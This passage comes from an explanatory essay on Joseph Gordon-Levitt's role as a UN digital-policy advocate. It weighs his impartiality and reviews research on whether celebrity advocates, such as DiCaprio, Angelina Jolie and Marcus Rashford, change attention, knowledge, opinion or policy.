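The setting also helps him, since he was speaking at a magazine's dinner and *TIME*'s summary of the speech described him as "the actor and advocate". The UN terms do not require him to stop campaigning as a private citizen. He would be an odd choice of advocate if they did, because people pay attention to him largely for his campaigning. On his newsletter, the video for the Utah bill has drawn more than 9,000 likes, while his essay praising the UN has drawn just over 430.

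The UN also can't claim that it didn't know his views when it appointed him, and it could have found a neutral explainer if it had wanted one. He had already called for a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it met safety standards. Before the appointment, TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development* called him an "outspoken opponent of AI". That description was unfair, since he uses AI and likes a good deal of it.

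The UN's foreknowledge explains why it might tolerate the remark, but does not show that the remark was impartial. The comparison with Guterres is strong for the UN as a whole but weaker for the IGF, because companies are supposed to be equal participants in the forum, whereas oil companies do not help to run the UN's climate talks on an equal footing with governments. On balance, the speech probably stays within the published terms, because he was not speaking for the UN and was criticising conduct, however loosely. Repeating it on an IGF stage would be much harder to defend.

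His support for particular bills is the more serious test, and he has been luckier with the timing there. Asking a country's legislature to pass or repeal a named law means taking a side in that country's politics, which is closer to what the UN means by partiality. All the lobbying that the Federation of American Scientists lists had ended by the end of February, before the public knew about his UN role. If he goes back to Utah or Washington in 2027 to support a new bill, he will do it as a UN advocate whether or not he mentions the title. He could reduce the confusion by stating each time that he is speaking for himself, and the UN could ask him to.

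The UN does not appear to have commented on the speech or on the Dialog list. Its silence could mean that officials approve, that they disapprove and have told him so privately, or that no journalist has asked. His visit to the UN in the autumn does not show which explanation is right, since the reports do not show whether it came before or after the dinner. The forum's staff also have little reason to rebuke him publicly, since doing so would bring the remark to many people who never heard it.

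## Do celebrity advocates change public understanding or policy?

The UN gave Gordon-Levitt his title in the hope that people would listen to someone famous and understand digital policy better as a result. Researchers have tested parts of this idea, mostly on campaigns about health, climate and charity. A celebrity might draw attention to a subject, teach people about it, change their opinions or influence a government, but doing one does not guarantee the next. There is good evidence that celebrities draw attention, and progressively weaker evidence for the other effects.

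### Vaccination tweets in Indonesia

*Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?* (Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2023) reports the best experiment on attention, which ran on Twitter in Indonesia in 2015 and 2016. The researchers recruited 37 well-known people, including musicians and actors, along with nine organisations and 1,032 ordinary users, mostly students. All of them let the researchers post from their accounts. The messages came at random from a set of 550 approved by the Ministry of Health, so the celebrities chose neither the wording nor the timing.

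Celebrities have many followers, so their posts reach many people even if nobody cares who wrote them. To separate the effect of a celebrity's name from the effect of this reach, the researchers used the way Twitter displayed retweets. It showed only the original author and the person who had just passed the message on. If a singer wrote a message and a fan retweeted it, the fan's followers saw the singer's name. If a student wrote it, and the singer and then the fan retweeted it, the fan's followers saw only the student's and the fan's names. People liked or retweeted the messages 72 per cent more often when they could see the celebrity's name.

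The celebrities' own followers knew the celebrity was involved either way, but they responded three times as often to messages the celebrity seemed to have written as to messages the celebrity had passed on. The UN wants Gordon-Levitt to publicise the work of the forum's groups, but people will probably pay more attention if he speaks for himself, which would give the UN less control over what he says.

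Naming a source, such as the health ministry, cut retweets by 27 per cent. The researchers suggest that people share things partly to show they can recognise good information, and that naming a source makes this too easy. The result only just reached statistical significance, and the experiment did not test whether people believed the sourced messages more. Gordon-Levitt often sends people to Stuart Russell's book, which is good advice, but the result suggests that naming a source may make people less likely to pass on what he says.

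Alatas and colleagues also surveyed 2,441 of the accounts' followers by phone. Half the celebrities posted before the survey and half after it, so chance affected how many messages each person had seen. Seeing about 15 more messages raised the share who had heard of the campaign's slogan by 21 per cent, but from a base of under 8 per cent.

The gains in knowledge were smaller. The share who knew that Indonesia makes its own vaccines rose by about 2.5 percentage points from 57.5 per cent, and even that increase could be due to chance. This fact matters to Muslims worried about pork products in imported vaccines. Knowledge of three other facts, including that vaccination is free, did not improve. People who saw more messages reported more vaccinations among their friends and neighbours, but the researchers found no effect on whether they vaccinated their own children.

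### Leonardo DiCaprio at the Oscars

On 28 February 2016, Leonardo DiCaprio called for action on climate change in his Oscar acceptance speech, in front of 34.5 million live viewers. *Big Data Sensors of Organic Advocacy* (Leas, Althouse and colleagues, 2016) compared tweets and Google searches after the speech with forecasts from earlier trends. Tweets about climate change or global warming were 636 per cent above the forecast that day. Google searches for "climate change" were 261 per cent above the forecast that day and still 39 per cent above it four days later.

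The researchers point out that the UN climate conference in Paris a few months earlier had raised daily tweets by an average of only 200 per cent. But the conference lasted 13 days, so if the normal level of tweets was similar on both occasions, it produced about four times as many extra tweets in total as the speech did on its day. A celebrity can briefly draw more attention than a UN meeting, which is useful mainly if somebody has prepared something for the new audience to read.

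People also searched for what DiCaprio had mentioned. Searches for "hottest year" rose by 342 per cent, while searches for "electric car", which he had not mentioned, stayed normal. So an advocate who wants people to find their local internet forum should name it.

It is less clear whether celebrities get an issue into the news. Leas and colleagues estimated that news coverage of climate change rose by 54 per cent after the speech, but the estimate was so uncertain that coverage may not have risen at all. Trevor Thrall and colleagues had already questioned the power of celebrity advocates. According to *Celebrity adoption of charitable causes oversold*, a 2008 press release on their research, they argued that the media had become too fragmented for many people or issues to hold the public's attention for long. But they thought celebrities were becoming more useful for reaching particular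 audiences.

In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Kansas, Harvey found that when celebrities and politicians spoke on a public issue, celebrities produced larger spikes of media attention. Joint appearances by celebrities and politicians had mixed results. These findings are compatible with Thrall's, since a large spike can be brief.

### What women did after Angelina Jolie's disclosure

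Angelina Jolie wrote in *The New York Times* on 14 May 2013 about having both breasts removed to prevent cancer. She carried a dangerous mutation in the BRCA1 gene. Insurers keep records of genetic tests and operations, so researchers could measure what women did next without having to ask them.

Desai and Jena (2016), in *Do celebrity endorsements matter?*, used insurance claims for 9.5 million American women aged 18 to 64 to compare testing rates in the 15 working days before and after the article. They made the same comparison for 2012 in case testing always rises in May.

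| Daily BRCA tests per 100,000 women | Before 14 May | After 14 May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.71 | 1.13 | +0.42 |
| 2012 | 0.58 | 0.55 | −0.03 |

The difference between the two changes is 0.45 tests a day, an increase of 64 per cent. Some of the increase may have come from news coverage of a pending US Supreme Court ruling on whether a company could patent the genes. But the jump was so sudden that Jolie probably caused most of it.

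The harder question is whether the right women got tested. Only a small minority carry such a mutation, and the test is most useful to women with a strong family history of cancer. After the article, the share of tested women who had a mastectomy within 60 days fell from 10 to 7 per cent, as medwireNews (2016) reports. Becker's Hospital Review's *Celebrity health announcements may not motivate people who need testing the most* puts the rise in monthly testing over the rest of that year at 37 per cent. Before the article, then, 100 tests led to about 10 operations, and afterwards 137 tests led to about 9.6. On this rough arithmetic the extra tests led to no extra operations. Desai and Jena concluded that the additional tests had probably not found new mutations that called for surgery. (Some women with a mutation choose regular scans instead, so operations are an imperfect guide.)

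Liede, Cai and colleagues (2018) disagreed in *Risk-reducing mastectomy rates in the US*. Several of them worked for the drug company Amgen. They used the same insurance database but followed women until September 2016, and stopped counting anyone diagnosed with breast or ovarian cancer, because a mastectomy after that is usually treatment. They found that preventive mastectomies grew by 0.2 per cent a month before the article and by 0.9 per cent a month afterwards.

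This is good evidence that Jolie had a lasting effect, but weak evidence that she reached the right people. The trend changed among women with no earlier genetic test on record, but not among those who had already been tested and knew the most about their own risk. However, the researchers also counted women tested in the month before surgery as having no earlier test. When they left out women with very early, non-invasive cancers, the change in the growth rate was no longer statistically significant.

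British results were more encouraging. Gareth Evans and colleagues found in *The Angelina Jolie effect* that referrals to clinics for women with a family history of breast cancer rose nearly 2.5-fold in June and July 2013. They judged the referrals appropriate, although the numbers strained the clinics, according to PLOS Blogs' *The Angelina Effect and the Mixed Blessing of Celebrities and Risk Awareness*. New national guidelines came out at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the rise was due to Jolie. The guidelines may also have helped doctors decide whom to refer.

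Publicity without that kind of filter can do harm. After the singer Kylie Minogue announced in her thirties that she had breast cancer, biopsies surged among Australian women aged 25 to 44, but doctors did not diagnose more cancers, according to PLOS Blogs. The additional biopsies put women through a medical procedure for very little benefit.

### Hearing a story and understanding it

Jolie's article was clear, and she urged women to consult experts and make their own choices. Three weeks later, Dina Borzekowski and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 American adults. Three in four knew about her operation, and nearly half of those could recall her cancer risk before it. But fewer than 10 per cent of those who remembered the figure knew enough to compare it with an average woman's risk, according to Newswise's *Awareness of Angelina Jolie's preventive mastectomy not linked to greater knowledge*.

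The story may have left some people more confused. Among people with a close relative who had had cancer, 39 per cent of those who knew the story thought their own risk was above average, compared with 59 per cent of those who did not know it. The researchers did not assign anyone to hear the story, so the two groups may already have differed. Only 3.4 per cent of those who knew the story had read the article, and most had heard about it on television. Gordon-Levitt faces the same difficulty, because many more people will see a headline about him than watch a 48-minute conversation on Section 230.

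David Lumenta and colleagues in Austria got a better result, partly because they happened to have polled 1,000 women about breast reconstruction shortly before Jolie's announcement. They polled another 1,000 afterwards. The share who knew that surgeons can rebuild a breast from a woman's own tissue rose from 57.6 to 68.9 per cent, according to Live Science's *'Angelina Effect' Is Real*. About a fifth of the second group said the coverage of Jolie had affected their interest in breast cancer, according to the abstract of *The Angelina effect revisited* (2015). The study had no comparison group, but an 11-point rise in three months would be large without some outside cause.

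The Austrian women had to learn only that an option existed, while the Americans had to compare two probabilities. People seem to pick up the first kind of knowledge from celebrity news much more easily than the second. Digital policy involves both. Gordon-Levitt could probably teach a large audience that Section 230 exists and shields platforms from lawsuits. Teaching them what its repeal would do to a small forum would be much harder, since that depends on how courts treat moderation and what a lawsuit costs. Someone who learned only the first part might become more confident in supporting repeal without better understanding its effects.

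### How little people notice

Most celebrity advocacy is less dramatic than a film star's health announcement. Dan Brockington and Spensor Henson studied this ordinary kind in Britain for *Signifying the public*, using surveys of 1,111 and 1,999 people and nine focus groups. Three-quarters of respondents said they had not responded to celebrity advocacy in any way. Two-thirds could not name any celebrity linked with well-known charities such as Oxfam and Amnesty International, according to Marketing Week's *Celebrity endorsements fail to boost engagement with charities* (2014).

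Brockington acknowledges that people are not always aware of what has influenced them, so the 75 per cent may be too high. But this explains the failure to name anyone less easily. The people who enjoyed celebrity news most tended to be the least interested in celebrities' good causes, because they liked celebrity news for not being worthy or political. Markham (2014), in *The Divergent Uses of Celebrity*, likewise found that people who followed celebrities closely as well as the main news were the least likely to take part in any form of politics.

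Brockington found that 74 per cent of respondents thought other people paid more attention to celebrities than they did. Most people can be below the average if a few devoted fans pay a great deal of attention, so he goes too far in calling this result impossible. But only 3 per cent thought other people might care less about celebrity than they did, so he is probably right that people overestimate everyone else's interest. UN officials and charity managers may make the same mistake when they recruit a celebrity.

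### Changing minds

Good research on public opinion is scarcer. During the 2008 presidential race, Andrew Pease and Paul Brewer ran an experiment in which some people read that Oprah Winfrey had endorsed Barack Obama. Those people were more inclined to vote for him and thought him more likely to win, but they did not like him any better. Harvey also ran an experiment and concluded that celebrities can compete with politicians at persuasion and sometimes do better.

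Duthie, Veríssimo and colleagues tested a made-up conservation campaign on an online sample in *The effectiveness of celebrities in conservation marketing*. People who saw advertisements with a celebrity were more willing to engage with them than people who saw an unknown person, but they remembered the message less well. For an advocate whose job is to explain things, the weaker recall matters more than the added engagement.

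Advocates may also be more persuasive when their audience doesn't expect the message. Donald Trump publicly recommended the Covid-19 vaccines, which many of his supporters distrusted, and they may have taken the advice more seriously from him than from a health official. When Gordon-Levitt, a Hollywood actor, criticises AI companies for using artists' work, he is saying roughly what people expect, and he has a financial interest in the issue. He might persuade more people when he says what he likes about AI, or when he appears with a Republican such as Doug Fiefia.

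### Do governments listen?

Scholars of international relations have debated "celebrity diplomacy" since the 2000s, when Andrew Cooper wrote a book with that title. Cooper argues that celebrities can bridge the gap between professional diplomats and the public. Ilan Kapoor attacks celebrity humanitarianism as part of a "capitalist celebrity machine" that takes the politics out of poverty and is undemocratic. *Human rights, democracy and celebrity* places the two at opposite ends of the debate.

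Mark Wheeler's view in *The democratic worth of celebrity politics in an era of late modernity* (2012) is closer to Cooper's. He builds on John Street's argument that celebrity politics can strengthen democracy, and judges it by the involvement, voice and results it gives people. By that standard, Gordon-Levitt's news conference in Washington did reasonably well on voice, because bereaved parents spoke for themselves, but has so far done badly on results. Kapoor's complaint that celebrities take the politics out of issues doesn't fit Gordon-Levitt well, since he names companies and bills. Kapoor's complaint that celebrity advocacy is undemocratic is more serious, because nobody elected Gordon-Levitt and most parents with the same worries cannot get a hearing at the UN.

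None of this shows that celebrities change policy, and Street himself has become careful about claiming that they do. Street (2024) discusses the footballer Marcus Rashford, who in June 2020 publicly asked the British government to keep feeding poor children over the summer holidays. The government had refused, but it gave way a day after his open letter. Rashford appeared to have succeeded, though the children's minister said on television that she was responsible for the change. In a digest of the article for The Political Quarterly, Street warns that neither press reports of a celebrity's power nor the celebrity's own claims are evidence of it.

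Rashford very likely made a difference, given the timing. He had advantages that Gordon-Levitt lacks. He had relied on free school meals as a child, he asked for one thing that ministers could grant immediately, and no large industry was lobbying against it.

Brockington thinks celebrities have their main influence in private. According to the University of Manchester's *Use celebrities wisely, Professor urges charities*, he believes they sway business and government leaders more than the public. He calls elites' enthusiasm for celebrity advocates "unmistakable", which fits what happened in Utah, where lawmakers left other meetings to have their picture taken with Gordon-Levitt. But the bill still died, and posing for a photograph is much less risky for a politician than voting against the White House.

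If Brockington is right, celebrity advocacy favors causes that can attract a celebrity, whether or not the public cares about them. The World Peace Foundation's *Designer Activism and Post-Democracy* goes further and argues that celebrity campaigns are a way for elites to manage public debate. Its evidence is that some charities, such as Médecins Sans Frontières, do without celebrities and lose no income. This evidence is weak because nobody knows what those charities would have raised with a celebrity.

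### Does any of this apply to AI?

Few people had thought about BRCA1 before Jolie wrote about it, but many already have views on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults conducted from 24 to 28 September by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Sixty-four per cent said AI was developing too fast in the United States, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, and only 8 per cent said too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

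Most Americans already think AI needs watching, so Gordon-Levitt does not need to convince them. If Congress has not acted, a lack of public concern is probably not the main reason, and raising concern from 64 to 70 per cent might change very little. But the poll did not measure what people know. Someone can think AI is moving too fast without knowing what any bill would do about it, so an advocate still has plenty to explain.

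People's distrust of politicians may help him. In the same poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21 per cent the Republicans, while 39 per cent trusted neither. An advocate from outside both parties has a chance to win the trust of that last group, as long as he does not come to look partisan. This gives the UN a practical reason to care about his impartiality, in addition to any rule that requires it.

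The vaccination campaign in Indonesia also had an easier subject. Health officials agreed on what people should do and could approve 550 messages in advance. The UN could approve simple facts about digital policy, such as what its forum can decide or whether a country has a data protection law, but not a message on whether to repeal Section 230, because its members have no common position and experts disagree.

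The poll covered only Americans, and most of the research comes from rich countries. The Indonesian celebrities were mostly famous at home, which may have helped them. PLOS Blogs cites a review by Seth Noar and colleagues in which celebrities' health announcements had more influence on people who identified with them, usually because of a similar age, sex or race. A Kenyan actor might therefore do more than Gordon-Levitt to interest Kenyans in internet policy. To reach people in developing countries, the UN could ask the local forums to find their own advocates and have Gordon-Levitt appear alongside them.

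### How the UN could find out

The published terms of his role mention a minimum number of activities a year but do not specify it. This minimum is the closest the terms come to a measure of success, and it would measure only effort. It is unclear whether UN DESA has set any other target. The effects of raising awareness are hard to measure, as UN staff told inspectors in 2006, but a survey could measure some of them.

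Suppose the UN recruited 4,500 people in a few countries where it wants to reach the public. It would first ask them factual questions about digital policy, and then divide them at random into three groups. One group would watch a set of short videos by Gordon-Levitt, another would watch an unknown presenter read the same scripts, and the last would watch videos about something else. A month later everyone would answer the questions again. The results might look like these invented figures:

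| Group | Correct answers before | Correct answers after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon-Levitt | 30% | 39% | 9 points |
| Unknown presenter, same script | 30% | 36% | 6 points |
| Unrelated videos | 30% | 32% | 2 points |

Here the last group's gain is the change that would have happened without the videos, perhaps because AI was in the news. Subtracting it leaves a gain of 7 points from Gordon-Levitt's videos. The scripts alone account for 4 of those points, and his presence accounts for the other 3. In a survey without the comparison groups, all 9 points would have seemed to be his effect.

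With 1,500 people in each group, the UN would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points. To detect a gain as small as the one in Indonesia, it would need about 6,000 people per group. The UN should also ask about common misunderstandings, given what happened with Jolie, and include a few questions on subjects the videos do not cover. If those answers improved just as much, something other than the videos would probably be responsible. Questions about whether people want stricter laws should go in a separate part of the survey, because people can change their minds without learning anything.

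The forum has little money for this, but it might not have to pay. Australia's foreign ministry funded the Indonesian experiment, and university economists ran it.

Counting views would be much cheaper than a survey, but it would not show whether the videos changed public understanding. A view may last three seconds, or come from a fan who has seen the video four times. Someone who watches the whole video may still remember the actor and forget the point. View counts are useful only in combination with a survey. If 100,000 people watched the videos and the true gain was 7 percentage points, about 7,000 of them would have learned the answer to a typical question. Judging Gordon-Levitt by views alone would also give him a reason to make whatever holds people's attention, which is the incentive he objects to in social media companies.

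Gordon-Levitt has apparently not yet begun the outreach through local forums, so the UN can still run a baseline survey. His term ends in early 2028, which leaves a little over a year to do that, send out the videos and repeat the survey.
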